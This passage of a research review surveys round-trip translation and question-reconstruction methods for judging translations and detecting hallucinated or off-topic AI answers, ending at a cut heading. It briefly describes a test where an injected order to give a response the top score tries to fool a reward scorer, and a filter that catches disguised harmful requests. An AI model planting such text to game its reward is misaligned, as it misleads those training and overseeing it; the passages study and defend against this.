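Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, suspected that BLEU had made round trips look worse than they were, because it penalises paraphrases. In one of their examples, "it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back as "it will not change student behavior immediately". BLEU scored this among the worst 51 of 1,997 round trips, although the meaning was the same. Moon and colleagues instead used language models to compare the meanings of the original and returned sentences.

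The test used systems from the 2019 WMT competition in 15 translation directions. Google Translate translated their output back into the source language. Human raters had already scored the forward translations. The table gives the average correlation with those ratings when each system receives one overall score.

| Measure | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip, compared by BLEU | 0.60 | 0.22 |
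| Round trip, compared by meaning (BERTScore) | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Forward translation, compared with a human reference by BLEU | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Comparing meanings clearly helped, although using a human reference still worked better. Results also varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. For translation out of English, the meaning-based round trip had a correlation of 0.95 for German but only 0.07 for Chinese. The score worked best when the competing systems differed widely in quality. When Moon and colleagues kept only the best few systems, the correlations generally fell towards zero or below.

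The results were much weaker for single sentences. Given two translations of the same sentence, the meaning-based round trip agreed with human raters about which was better in roughly 56 percent of cases into English and 63 percent out of English, compared with 50 percent for guessing. (These percentages follow from the rank correlations of 0.118 and 0.268 that Moon and colleagues report.) A version of BLEU that uses a human reference agreed with them in about 61 and 68 percent of cases, so the task is hard for any automatic measure.

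Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, offered another explanation for the old negative results. Statistical translation systems often copied words they did not know straight into the output. A copied word counts as an error in the forward translation but matches the original perfectly after the round trip. Zhuo and colleagues built statistical systems for six translation directions and tested them both with unknown words copied and with them dropped. The correlation between round-trip and forward BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 with copying, and between 0.99 and 1.00 without it.

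This striking reversal comes from a small number of systems, and translation quality was measured by BLEU against reference translations, not by human judgment. Rank correlations, which consider only the order of the systems, improved much less. From German to English, the rank correlation without copying was 0.20, while the ordinary correlation was 1.00. The round trip evidently tracked large differences in quality better than it ordered similar systems.

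Zhuo and colleagues also used round-trip scores to predict the forward scores of five neural systems on ten language pairs from the 2020 WMT competition. For English-to-German translation, for example, they could translate an English text into German and back, or a German text into English and back. The average correlation was 0.58 when the trip started in the source language and 0.86 when it started in the target language. Starting in the target language probably works better because the English-to-German step comes last, so its output can be compared directly with the original German text. An overseer who has only a question and an answer has no clear equivalent of this option.

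Round-trip scores slightly improved a stronger method of predicting human ratings of single sentences. A model trained to predict these ratings achieved correlations of 0.47 for Chinese–English and 0.64 for English–German. Adding round-trip scores raised these to 0.48 and 0.67. Round-trip scores alone achieved 0.22 and 0.44.

### How bad translations pass

Copying source words is the simplest way for a bad translation to pass a back-translation check. In an example from Zhuo and colleagues, a system leaves the English words "reclassified" and "Biotech" in its German output, and both come back unchanged. A better system translates "Biotech" as "Biotechnologie", which comes back as "Biotechnology" and loses points for not matching. In the German–English tests, neural systems copied around 9 percent of words, compared with 17 to 21 percent for older statistical systems. Most of the words the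 neural systems copied were proper nouns, which are often the same in both languages.

A bad literal translation can also translate back into the original text. Somers had a system translate "tit for tat" into Portuguese. It produced the meaningless "melharuco para o tat", which the same system translated back into "tit for tat". He explained that the systems of the time translated word for word when they could not analyse a sentence, so the backward translation recovered most of the original words, however bad the forward translation was. The same thing can happen with a single wrong word. If a system translates the "bank" of a river into German as "Bank", which means a bench or a financial institution, the backward translation will probably still be "bank".

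In other cases, the backward system restores information that the forward translation left out. Moon and colleagues describe a forward translation that shortened "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", and a backward system that restored the full name. They suggest this happens more with backward systems trained on the competition's own news data. Such a system has learned which Kim appears in the news. The backward system with the best BLEU score did not give the most accurate quality estimates, perhaps partly for this reason.

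Round trips also produce false alarms. Somers found that an acceptable Italian sentence about following a link to a home page came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." *SemMT* (2020), a paper on a method for testing translation software, notes that a round trip tests two translations at once and does not show which one failed. It also points out that Chinese and Japanese nouns have the same form in the singular and the plural. A correct Chinese translation of "the cats" may therefore come back as "the cat".

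Zhuo and colleagues found a partial remedy for copying. They had every system translate every other system's output back, rather than its own, and averaged the scores. They tested this on a group of seven systems, two of which were statistical systems that copied unknown words and five of which did not copy. When each system checked itself, the scores never identified the copying systems, and their correlation with true quality was −0.40. Cross-checking identified both copying systems in all four language pairs tested and raised the correlation to 0.92. If one system can reverse an error, several others are less likely to reverse it too. Cross-checking would not expose an error that all the systems make and reverse in the same way.

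### Hallucinated translations and recent benchmarks

A hallucinated translation is fluent but has little to do with its source. A language model may give it a high score, so a noisy channel system depends on the backward model to reject it. Round-trip translation should also detect it, since even a competent translator could not recover the source from unrelated text.

Using reconstruction only in training appears to be less effective. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tests methods, including reconstruction training, for translating texts unlike the training data. These methods improved translation quality, but the translations still conveyed too little of the source's meaning. The paper suggests this may be partly because the reconstruction models did not use the backward direction when choosing a translation, and proposes noisy channel reranking to address this.

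More recent work applies round trips to general-purpose language models. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sent 200 English texts through eight sequences of four languages each and back into English. Another language model compared the result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a hallucination. A score of 80 counted as a pass, so one critical error was enough to fail.

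The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed on 97 percent of texts in the sequences of widely used languages. In the two sequences that included languages such as Quechua and Amharic, it passed on 59 percent, and 14 of the 22 model configurations passed on 3 percent or fewer. Skorobogat and colleagues report hallucinations, omissions and gradual changes of meaning among the failures. Each text went through five translations, so we can't tell from a failure alone which language caused it.

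They also ran simple round trips through seven languages and compared the results with user ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote on the outputs of competing models. The rank correlation was 0.94, while two well-known multilingual benchmarks had slightly negative correlations with the same ratings. The 0.94 figure comes from only six configurations of three model families and, like the earlier positive results, concerns the average quality of whole systems.

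Skorobogat and colleagues accept that a correct round trip does not guarantee a correct intermediate translation. To see how much this matters, they tested sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and other traditional difficulties. Models ranked in nearly the same order as on the main benchmark, with a correlation of 0.95. However, both tests use round trips, so the correlation does not show whether either one misses bad intermediate translations. Their manual inspection is more informative. Stronger models often preserved awkward or overly literal wording when translating back, apparently because they were instructed to translate faithfully. Such a model is less likely to repair errors, but it would still turn a literal translation of "tit for tat" back into the original idiom.

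*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark covering 29 languages, guards against another kind of false pass, in which the model simply repeats the original sentence. The model under test translates each sentence back in a separate request, without any context from the first. The same model still translates in both directions, so the result mixes the quality of the forward and backward translations, which the paper lists among the method's limitations.

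### From translations to answers

Some of these problems have close counterparts in question answering. Leakage resembles the copying of untranslated words. A reconstructor can also repair an omission. If an assistant gives only the Mill Street pharmacy's opening time, the reconstructor may produce a question about both opening and closing hours, because people usually want both. The incomplete answer would get full marks, just as "Kim" did. The gap between results for whole systems and for single sentences suggests that reconstruction may be more useful for comparing two assistants over many questions than for deciding whether to trust one answer.

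The main difference is that a translation should preserve the content of its source, while an answer should add information that the question lacks. Yu and colleagues make a similar distinction when they suggest that back-translation for training data is practical only where input and output contain roughly the same information. In translation, anything missing from the back-translation may be an error, because the original sentence contains everything the translation should convey. The pharmacy question does not contain the closing time, so comparing the inferred question with the real one does not check the most important part of the answer.

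Adding a language model would not fill this gap. In translation, the backward model checks the meaning and the language model checks the fluency, which covers most of what a translation needs. Suppose a noisy channel model had to choose between the true answer, "The Mill Street pharmacy closes at one on Saturdays", and the same sentence with "six". The backward model could reconstruct the question equally well from either. If more shops close at six than at one, the language model will probably score "six" higher, and the system will choose the false answer.

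## How well does it catch false answers?

Reconstruction catches false answers more often than chance, but it misses many and rejects many true ones. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested one version on eight language models and found that a true answer outscored a false one about 71 to 74 percent of the time. Scores close to 100 percent come from a much easier task, in which each answer belongs to only one question.

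InterrogateLLM and Reverse Validation are the two detectors with the most detailed results. Both give the reconstructor a text that does not name its subject, so the reconstructor has to use world knowledge to identify it. This should be harder when the text is false.

### How InterrogateLLM reaches a decision

InterrogateLLM, a method by Yehuda and colleagues, prompts the reconstructor with sample pairs, each with the answer before the question, followed by the answer being tested. For films, each sample is a cast list followed by a question such as "What actors played in the 1995 movie Jumanji?"

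The reconstructor tries five times to write the original question. The temperature rises by 0.08 with each attempt, from 0.6, the default for the models tested, to 0.92. The increase is meant to add variety, because some models otherwise write the same question every time. In the fullest version, three models each write five questions.

If the average similarity between the inferred questions and the real one is below 0.91, the algorithm flags the answer as a hallucination. (One sentence in the paper gives the rule the wrong way round, but the algorithm and the rest of the explanation treat low similarity as the warning sign.)

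Yehuda and colleagues chose the 0.91 threshold using pairs of questions from the website Quora, not true and false answers. It was the similarity that best separated pairs with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings. So an answer passes if the inferred questions are, on average, close enough to the original to count as paraphrases of it.

### Films, books and capitals

The tests covered answers by GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023. The models had to list the casts of 3,000 films, say who wrote each of 3,000 books and what year it was published, and name the capitals of 181 countries.

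The table compares three methods by AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. SelfCheckGPT, an alternative to reconstruction, samples more answers to the same question and checks whether they support the first. The last column measures the similarity between the question and the answer without reconstructing the question.

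| Task | Answering model | False answers | InterrogateLLM, three reconstructors | SelfCheckGPT | Question–answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film casts | GPT-3 | 37% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Film casts | Llama-2 7B | 87% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Film casts | Llama-2 13B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Books | GPT-3 | 38% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Books | Llama-2 7B | 66% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
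| Books | Llama-2 13B | 58% | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Capitals | Llama-2 7B | 25% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Capitals | Llama-2 13B | 60% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

GPT-3 made no mistakes on capitals, so it has no AUC there. On films and books, InterrogateLLM beat SelfCheckGPT by 2 to 6 points. Yehuda and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT's extra samples often repeated the original mistake and so appeared to confirm it. Working backwards uses a different question, which may not trigger the same mistake.

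The nearly perfect scores on capitals are weak evidence for reconstruction, because comparing the question with the answer directly did almost as well. The direct comparison probably worked because the embedding model already places a capital's name close to its country's. The task is also unusually easy to reverse. "The capital is Canberra" leads to only one country, and a wrong capital usually leads to a different country or to none.

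In the paper's best-known result, from the film task, Llama-2 7B gave false answers 87 percent of the time, and InterrogateLLM detected them with a balanced accuracy of 81 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false answers that a method flags and the share of true answers that it passes. It suits this task because a method that flagged every answer would be right 87 percent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent.

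Even so, users could not rely on the answers that passed. Suppose the check caught 81 percent of false answers and passed 81 percent of true ones. If 870 of 1,000 answers were false and 130 were true, about 165 false answers and 105 true ones would pass. Roughly 61 percent of the answers that passed would therefore be false, even though the check had removed most of the false answers.

These figures also depend on how the benchmark defines a false answer. For films, Yehuda and colleagues divided the number of names in both the model's list and the true cast by the number in either, and counted any score below 80 percent as a hallucination. Their cast list for *Jumanji* has 26 names, so a model that correctly named only the ten leading actors would score 38 percent, and its answer would count as a hallucination although every name was right. A competent reconstructor would still recognise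 the film from that answer, and the benchmark would record that the check had missed a hallucination.

Repeating the reconstruction brought modest gains. When GPT-3 both answered and reconstructed the questions on the film task, making five attempts instead of one increased the AUC from 0.755 to 0.790. Raising the temperature across the five attempts increased it to 0.817. A single attempt from each of the three models gave 0.796, slightly more than five attempts from GPT-3 at a constant temperature.

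### Three admitted failures

Yehuda and colleagues describe three situations in which the method goes wrong. In one, several questions share an answer. For example, "The author is Agatha Christie, and it was published in 1934" is true of both *Murder on the Orient Express* and *Why Didn't They Ask Evans?* If the reconstructor chooses the wrong book, the method may flag a correct answer. This may be one reason the scores are lower for books than for films, since a long list of actors usually identifies a single film.

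A model can also hallucinate consistently in both directions. If it wrongly associates a group of actors with a film, it may list those actors when asked about the film and name that film when shown the actors. The reconstructed question then matches the original, so the false answer passes the check. Yehuda and colleagues saw this less often when they used several reconstructors, which might not all share the false association.

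The method also works poorly on answers that are mostly true. In the paper's example, a model lists the entire cast of a film and adds one actor who was not in it. The other names are enough to identify the film, so the method misses the false one.

The published scores hardly reflect this last failure. If a model names all four members of a cast and adds a fifth person, the overlap is exactly 80 percent, and the benchmark counts the answer as true. With a larger cast, one added name lowers the overlap even less. So the method usually loses no points for missing the added name, although the answer would misinform a reader who wanted to know whether that person appeared in the film.

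### Reverse Validation

Yang and colleagues tested Reverse Validation, in which a model has to identify the unnamed subject of a passage, on short encyclopedia articles that they had ChatGPT write about 300 subjects. They grouped the subjects by number of Google search results, a rough measure of how much text about them was in the model's training data.

Human annotators then checked every claim against Wikipedia and, where necessary, other websites. They labeled a passage false if it contained even one false or unverifiable detail. They found 14 false passages among the 100 on the best-known subjects and 40 among the 100 on the most obscure.

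The version that presents the details as a list of requirements did best, with an F1 score of 59.1 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for rejecting every passage. Of the passages this version rejected, 48.0 percent were false (its precision), and it rejected 76.9 percent of all false passages (its recall). The table converts the published precision and recall into numbers of passages.

| Search results for the subject | False passages rejected | True passages rejected |
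|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 34 of 40 | 33 of 60 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 17 of 24 | 12 of 76 |
| Over 1 million | 9 of 14 | 20 of 86 |
| All | 60 of 78 | 65 of 222 |

The method caught about three quarters of the false passages, but more than half of the passages it rejected were factual. When Yang and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT directly whether each passage contained false information, it judged all 300 to be factual and so missed every false one. The version of Reverse Validation that turns the details into a question did somewhat worse than the version that uses a list of requirements, with an F1 score of 52.3 percent.

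Another test ran the method on 200 GPT-3 biographies, each containing at least one error. The question version rejected 74.2 percent of them and the requirements version 67.2 percent. Some of the rejected passages had an error in only one sentence out of ten, so small errors sometimes make the reconstruction fail. But the test included no true passages, so a method that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent.

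Many of the mistaken rejections were due to different names for the same thing. For a passage about Maximilian II Emanuel, the model returned "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria", who is the same person. The method required an exact match, so it rejected the passage. Having a language model decide whether two names refer to the same thing reduced such mistakes but also let many more false passages through.

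In other cases, the check missed false passages because the facts had changed. ChatGPT wrote that the National Hockey League has 31 teams, but another team had joined in 2021. The reconstructor's knowledge was equally out of date, so it still recognised the league. Yang and colleagues consider this a limitation of every method that relies only on what a model already knows.

### True answers that don't work backwards

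The check's accuracy depends heavily on the reconstructor's knowledge. With Llama-2 7B in place of ChatGPT, the requirements version rejected about 70 of the 78 false passages, more than with ChatGPT, but it also rejected about 132 of the 222 true ones, twice as many as before. A weaker model fails to identify many subjects even when every detail is correct.

Some of these failures may come from the way language models learn facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. When given a description, the model supplied the right name 96.7 percent of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but never if they had put the name first. In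 the name-first case, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. When Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it answered correctly 79 percent of the time. When they gave it the parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though one correct reply in ten attempts counted as a success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This test is less direct, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. The most likely explanation is that people write about celebrities' parents far more often than about the parents' children.

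This matters for reconstruction because the check works from the answer back to the question, which is the harder direction. Suppose a model correctly answers the question about Tom Cruise's mother with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". A reconstructor that can't recall her son will infer some other question, and the check will reject a true answer.

The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Given the answer "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the reconstructor can easily produce the question. But the sentence also gives away the question, so an answer with the wrong name would pass too. Leaving the subject out of the answer prevents this, but then the reconstructor has to recall the fact backwards, from the mother to the son.

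### How newer models recall reversed facts

Recent models are much better at recalling facts in reverse, though still worse than in the original direction. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked which facts each model could reproduce in their original context, and counted those as stored. They then asked about the stored facts in both directions. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of them in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse.

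The missing facts were often still in the model. When Calderon and colleagues offered several possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Letting a model reason before answering also helped, and for GPT-5 it reduced the gap between reversed and direct questions from 9 points to 2.

These results suggest that a detector might make fewer false rejections if the reconstructor reasoned before writing a question, or if it chose the real question from a list of candidates. The second option would depend on the candidates. Neither option has a published test in a hallucination detector, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Calderon and colleagues also wrote their reversed questions so that each had exactly one correct answer, whereas a real reconstructor often works from less information, such as a bare name.

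Other work is less optimistic about whether models connect the two directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied how models store facts after training with methods that overcome the reversal curse. They found little sign of a single representation for both directions. The evidence was more consistent with two separate entries, and a model learned the reverse one only if training explicitly required it to predict the entity that originally came first.

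If so, reasoning can help a reconstructor find an existing reverse entry but can't supply one that training never created. Changing the training data may help with the missing entries. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a different data recipe to raise a small model's success rate on reversed facts from near zero to 50 percent.

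### Does the score measure familiarity?

Reversed recall is hardest for obscure facts. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages without reasoning, but only 63.3 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Models also make more errors about obscure subjects, so false answers could get lower reconstruction scores partly because their subjects tend to be obscure.

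The Reverse Validation results suggest that whether the method rejects a passage depends partly on how familiar the subject is. It rejected 55 percent of the true passages on the most obscure subjects, compared with 16 percent and 23 percent in the two groups of better-known subjects. But within each group, it still rejected a larger share of the false passages than of the true ones. For the most obscure subjects, it rejected 85 percent of the false passages.

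Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone can predict a model's errors. They used a language model with only 22.7 million parameters to represent each question as a vector. A classifier then learned to predict from this vector, without access to Llama-3-8B's answer or internal state, whether Llama would answer correctly. Its AUC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

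Three kinds of shortcut help explain this. Llama might be better at science than at history, so the topic alone predicts errors. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by guessing. Some questions have several correct answers, but the dataset accepts only one. For example, one dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, though he worked in several. A classifier can learn that the benchmark often marks answers to such questions wrong, without learning anything about what Llama knows.

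The shortcuts made some hallucination detectors look better than they were. On the ParaRel dataset, a detector that used Llama's internal state had an AUC of 0.89, but the small model given only the question reached 0.83. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested on questions from different topics, the two scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58.

These detectors were trained, and they made their predictions before Llama wrote an answer. InterrogateLLM has no such training, and its threshold comes from unrelated data, so it cannot learn which topics are often marked wrong in a benchmark. It could still benefit from how familiar the subject of a question is. The AUC values for films and books compare answers to different questions, so a detector can raise its AUC by giving high scores to famous films, which models more often get right. A better test would compare a true and a false answer to the same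 question, which would keep familiarity with the question constant.

### Tests on newer models

Others have since tested InterrogateLLM on newer models, with mixed results. In *HalluCounter*, Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues (2025) ran it with Llama-3-8B, using ten reconstructions and the original threshold of 0.91. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, its F1 score was 0.43, compared with 0.65 for SelfCheckGPT.

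The choice of questions may have contributed to this result. Quiz clues often hint indirectly at a well-known answer, and many other clues could lead to the same person or place. A reconstructor that sees only the answer is unlikely to produce a paraphrase of the original clue, which a threshold of 0.91 requires.

Deng and colleagues obtained better results on a wider range of tasks. They tested eight models, including Qwen3.5-35B and two Ministral 3 models, on seven benchmarks covering factual questions, conversation, mathematics, programming and software tool use. InterrogateLLM's average AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.74 across the eight models, and on each model it was the highest among the methods that needed no training. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between several answers to the same question, came second, only about half a point to two points behind. Deng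 and colleagues' own detector, which is trained on the internal states of other models, scored between 0.79 and 0.83.

InterrogateLLM scored between 0.68 and 0.75 for every model and task in these benchmarks, well below the 0.95 or more it reached on capitals. The benchmarks counted an honest "I don't know" as truthful, which probably lowered the method's scores because such a reply contains almost no information from which to reconstruct the question.

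There seems to be no comparable retest of Reverse Validation, whose published results come from ChatGPT and Llama-2. The InterrogateLLM retests also used models well behind the strongest systems of 2026. A stronger reconstructor would recall more facts from answer to question and reject fewer true answers. But a stronger answering model would make fewer errors about familiar subjects, so a larger share of its errors would concern rare facts, which are the hardest for reconstructors to recall.

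## Does it catch answers that drift from the question or dodge it?

Reconstruction catches answers that drift from the question more reliably than it catches false ones. An answer about something else usually leads the reconstructor to a different question, even if the reconstructor doesn't know the facts. The check is weaker against dodges, because a speaker can repeat a question without answering it. It also gives a low score to an honest "I don't know".

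### Picking the best of four answers

The most detailed evidence on drifting answers comes from FLIP, a method Wang and colleagues published in February 2026. They designed it for small language models, which often do badly at judging answers directly. They hypothesize that small models are better at writing a plausible question than at assessing an answer.

FLIP's full prompt tells the reconstructor to explain its reasoning briefly and then write one instruction, including any format or constraints the response suggests. It also tells the reconstructor not to add assumptions or follow the response's phrasing too closely. The reward is the F1 word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one.

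Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They used 1,313 instructions, each with four responses, and the method has to give the preferred response the highest score. Choosing at random would succeed 25 percent of the time. For comparison, the same models also judged the responses directly in three ways: rating each one from 1 to 10, choosing the best of the four, and comparing them in pairs.

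The table gives the average accuracy of FLIP and of the best judging method in each category. The last two columns exclude cases where a method produced no usable verdict.

| Category | FLIP | Best judging method | FLIP, usable verdicts only | Best judging method, usable verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 59.6% | 27.3% | 61.3% | 40.8% |
| Factuality | 27.9% | 20.0% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
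| Maths | 27.2% | 21.2% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Precise instructions | 23.3% | 18.0% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| Average | 34.5% | 21.0% | 40.2% | 34.3% |

FLIP was good at finding the response that stayed on topic. On factuality and maths it was only two or three points better than chance, and on precise instructions, such as a required format, it was slightly worse.

The paper's headline claim is that FLIP outperforms judging by 79.6 percent, which is the average of its relative advantages over three judging methods (99, 64 and 75 percent). But all three methods scored below chance on average, because Wang and colleagues counted a tie or an unreadable verdict as an error. For example, the smallest OLMo 2 model was only 1.7 percent accurate when it compared responses in pairs. FLIP's average of 34.5 percent is 38 percent higher than chance.

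Wang and colleagues defend their scoring rule on practical grounds, since a training procedure that receives no verdict has no reward to work with. When they counted only usable verdicts, FLIP's advantage over the three methods shrank to about 30 percent on average. About three quarters of it came from staying on topic. (This comparison is approximate, because each method failed on different cases.)

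Larger reconstructors improved the on-topic score but not the factuality score. With models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, FLIP averaged 70.3 percent on staying on topic, against 47.3 percent for the best judging method. On factuality it stayed at 27.9 percent, while judging in pairs rose to 32.9 percent. On maths, the judges scored 36.1 percent and FLIP scored 26.3 percent. A larger model evidently gets better at spotting a wrong answer when it can look for the error directly, but reconstruction gives it little chance to do that.

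A trained reward model is a better option for developers who can use one. One with only 0.6 billion parameters, trained on a large set of human and machine preferences, scored 79.5 percent on staying on topic, 58.0 percent on factuality and 71.6 percent on maths. These scores come from a public leaderboard with slightly more lenient rules, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Wang and colleagues recommend a trained model when one exists for the domain, and FLIP when there is no preference data.

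### How an error changes the inferred question

Wang and colleagues give an example of how FLIP can catch a factual error. If a model answers "pandas" when asked which animal symbolises the United States, the reconstructor may infer a question about China. This works because "pandas", like "Sydney" in the city example, correctly answers another familiar question. The check would probably fail if the answer repeated the question's wording.

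Another example is a request for twenty animated films from the 1990s. The rejected response included *Monsters, Inc. (2001)* and *Treasure Planet (2002)*. The reconstructor inferred a request for films released between 1991 and 2005, and the F1 score was 0.186, compared with 0.381 for the better response. Because the response listed the release dates, the reconstructor did not need to know them. If the response had misdated both films to the 1990s, the reconstructor would probably have inferred the right decade, and the response would have scored higher despite containing two more false statements.

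Even a clear change of topic may barely affect the score. One instruction asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The preferred response gave them, while the rejected one described how American public opinion changed after the bombings. The reconstructor correctly inferred a request about public opinion from the rejected response, yet the two responses' F1 scores were 0.341 and 0.318. The scores were close partly because only the request inferred from the rejected response included "1945".

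Despite such accidents, word overlap worked better than the alternatives. In a comparison using four Qwen3 models as reconstructors, its average accuracy was 37.4 percent, compared with 31.8 percent when a 32-billion-parameter model compared the two instructions and 27.7 percent for embedding vectors. Wang and colleagues suggest that embeddings rate different texts as too similar. For example, embeddings place "New York City" close to "Los Angeles", although swapping one for the other changes the question.

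### Choosing and training with the score

A benchmark with four prepared responses is easier than many practical uses, where the candidates all come from one model and look alike. Wang and colleagues therefore had a model write 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest FLIP score. Accuracy rose from 23.7 percent with a single response to 27.1 percent on competition maths problems, and from 54.0 to 62.5 percent on a test of following explicit instructions.

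Choosing responses by their word overlap with the instruction, without inferring anything, lowered accuracy to 22.3 percent on maths and 52.3 percent on instructions. So the gains did not come simply from selecting responses that shared words with the question.

The score also worked as a reward for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on 12,000 prompts from real conversations. Its average on five benchmarks rose from 62.3 to 64.6 with a 1.7-billion-parameter reconstructor, and to 64.9 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Training with direct ratings from the same two models gave averages of 63.5 and 64.1.

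The benchmarks score answers independently of FLIP, so the improvements are real, but modest and uneven. With the smaller reconstructor, accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 44.9 to 43.1 percent, while the score for following instructions rose from 75.4 to 81.3 percent. The results suggest that rewarding answers that fit the question can improve a model in general, but they are not evidence that the reward itself detects errors.

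An obvious way to cheat is to put the question into the answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting text into one of the bad responses. The text was either an order to give that response the highest score or GPT-5-mini's paraphrase of the instruction. FLIP remained more accurate than the judging methods at every model size, but they were less accurate to begin with, so this does not show that FLIP is safe from manipulation. The test also left out word-for-word copying, which Wang and colleagues consider easy to detect. Training could also push a model toward more effective wording than a single paraphrase.

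### Time-reversed language models

The time-reversed models of Yerram and colleagues provide a cleaner test of whether the direction of scoring matters, because they can be compared with similar models that score forwards. Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google model from 2023, wrote 16 answers to each of 805 questions. Several scoring methods each picked one answer per question, and a version of GPT-4 compared each pick with its own answer.

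| How the answer was chosen | Win rate against GPT-4, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| A single answer, with no selection | 24.4% |
| Most probable according to a separate forward model | 24.3% |
| Most probable according to Gemini itself | 27.1% |
| Best reverse score from a model trained in normal word order | 29.2% |
| Best reverse score from a model trained in reverse word order | 32.4% |

Scoring the question given the answer worked better than scoring the answer given the question, and training on reversed text helped further. The win rates in the table reflect GPT-4's preferences. A judge may prefer a relevant and detailed answer without noticing an error in it, so the win rates don't measure how often reverse scoring chose a true answer.

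The advantage was much larger in document retrieval, where relevance is the main requirement. Yerram and colleagues ranked a collection of medical papers by how well each one predicted a user's question. With a model trained in normal word order, this scored 48.1 out of 100 on a standard measure of ranking quality. Ranking by how well the question predicted each paper scored only 3.9. A short, everyday question gives a model little basis for predicting a technical paper, but a paper on diabetes makes a question about diabetes much more likely.

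Yerram and colleagues also used reconstruction as a safety filter. People sometimes disguise a harmful request to get it past a filter on incoming questions. The request's purpose may be clearer in the reply, which has to supply what the person wanted. Their method infers several possible requests from the reply and runs the same filter on them. If the filter rejects more than a set number, the system refuses the original request.

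This check was tested on harmful requests that a GPT-3.5 filter had missed. At the most sensitive setting reported, a model trained in reverse word order caught 82 percent of a small set of ordinary harmful questions and 47 percent of disguised attacks. It wrongly blocked 8 percent of the easy harmless questions and none of the difficult ones. A model trained in normal word order caught all of the ordinary harmful questions and 64 percent of the attacks, but it also blocked 17 percent of the difficult harmless questions.

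This filter does not compare the inferred request with the original. A mismatch is useful here because the inferred request may state more plainly what the person wanted than the disguised original does.

### How listeners miss a dodge

People are not very good at noticing when a speaker answers a different question. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) showed 333 people a mock political debate in which a speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care. Some listeners heard the moderator ask him about health care, and others heard the moderator ask about illegal drug use. Afterwards, the listeners were asked which of four topics the moderator's question had been about.

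When the speaker answered the question he was asked, 85 percent of listeners identified it correctly. When he dodged the question about drugs, only 45 percent did, and 40 percent thought the moderator had asked about health care. Rogers and Norton argue that listeners normally concentrate on whether they like and trust a speaker. After a dodge, 69 percent of listeners told to check whether he answered the question remembered it, compared with 39 percent of those given no particular instructions.

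In a preliminary test close to question reconstruction, Rogers and Norton gave 48 other people only the text of the speaker's answer and had them choose the question that fitted it best; 94 percent chose health care. People could easily work out which question the speaker had answered, but the debate's audience forgot which one the moderator had asked. A program that stores the real question avoids this problem.

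Keeping the question in view helped people remember it too. In another experiment, 39 percent remembered the question about drugs after the dodge, compared with 88 percent when the question stayed on screen while the speaker talked.

Dodges were harder to notice when the answer's topic was similar to the question's. In an experiment with 243 listeners, a speaker dodged questions about drugs or the War on Terror by talking about health care. 54 percent of listeners remembered the question when it concerned drugs, and 70 percent did when it concerned the War on Terror. Listeners also trusted and liked the speaker less when he dodged the terrorism question, but when he dodged the drugs question, they rated him about as highly as when he answered the question directly. In a further experiment, listeners gave a fluent dodge better ratings than a hesitant answer to the question asked.

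An automatic check can make a similar mistake when it compares questions by wording. Suppose the moderator asks, "What should we do about the illegal drug problem in America?" and the reconstructor infers, "What should we do about universal health care in America?" The reconstruction correctly reveals the dodge, but the F1 score is still about 0.7 because the two questions share most of their words.

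### Evasive answers in politics

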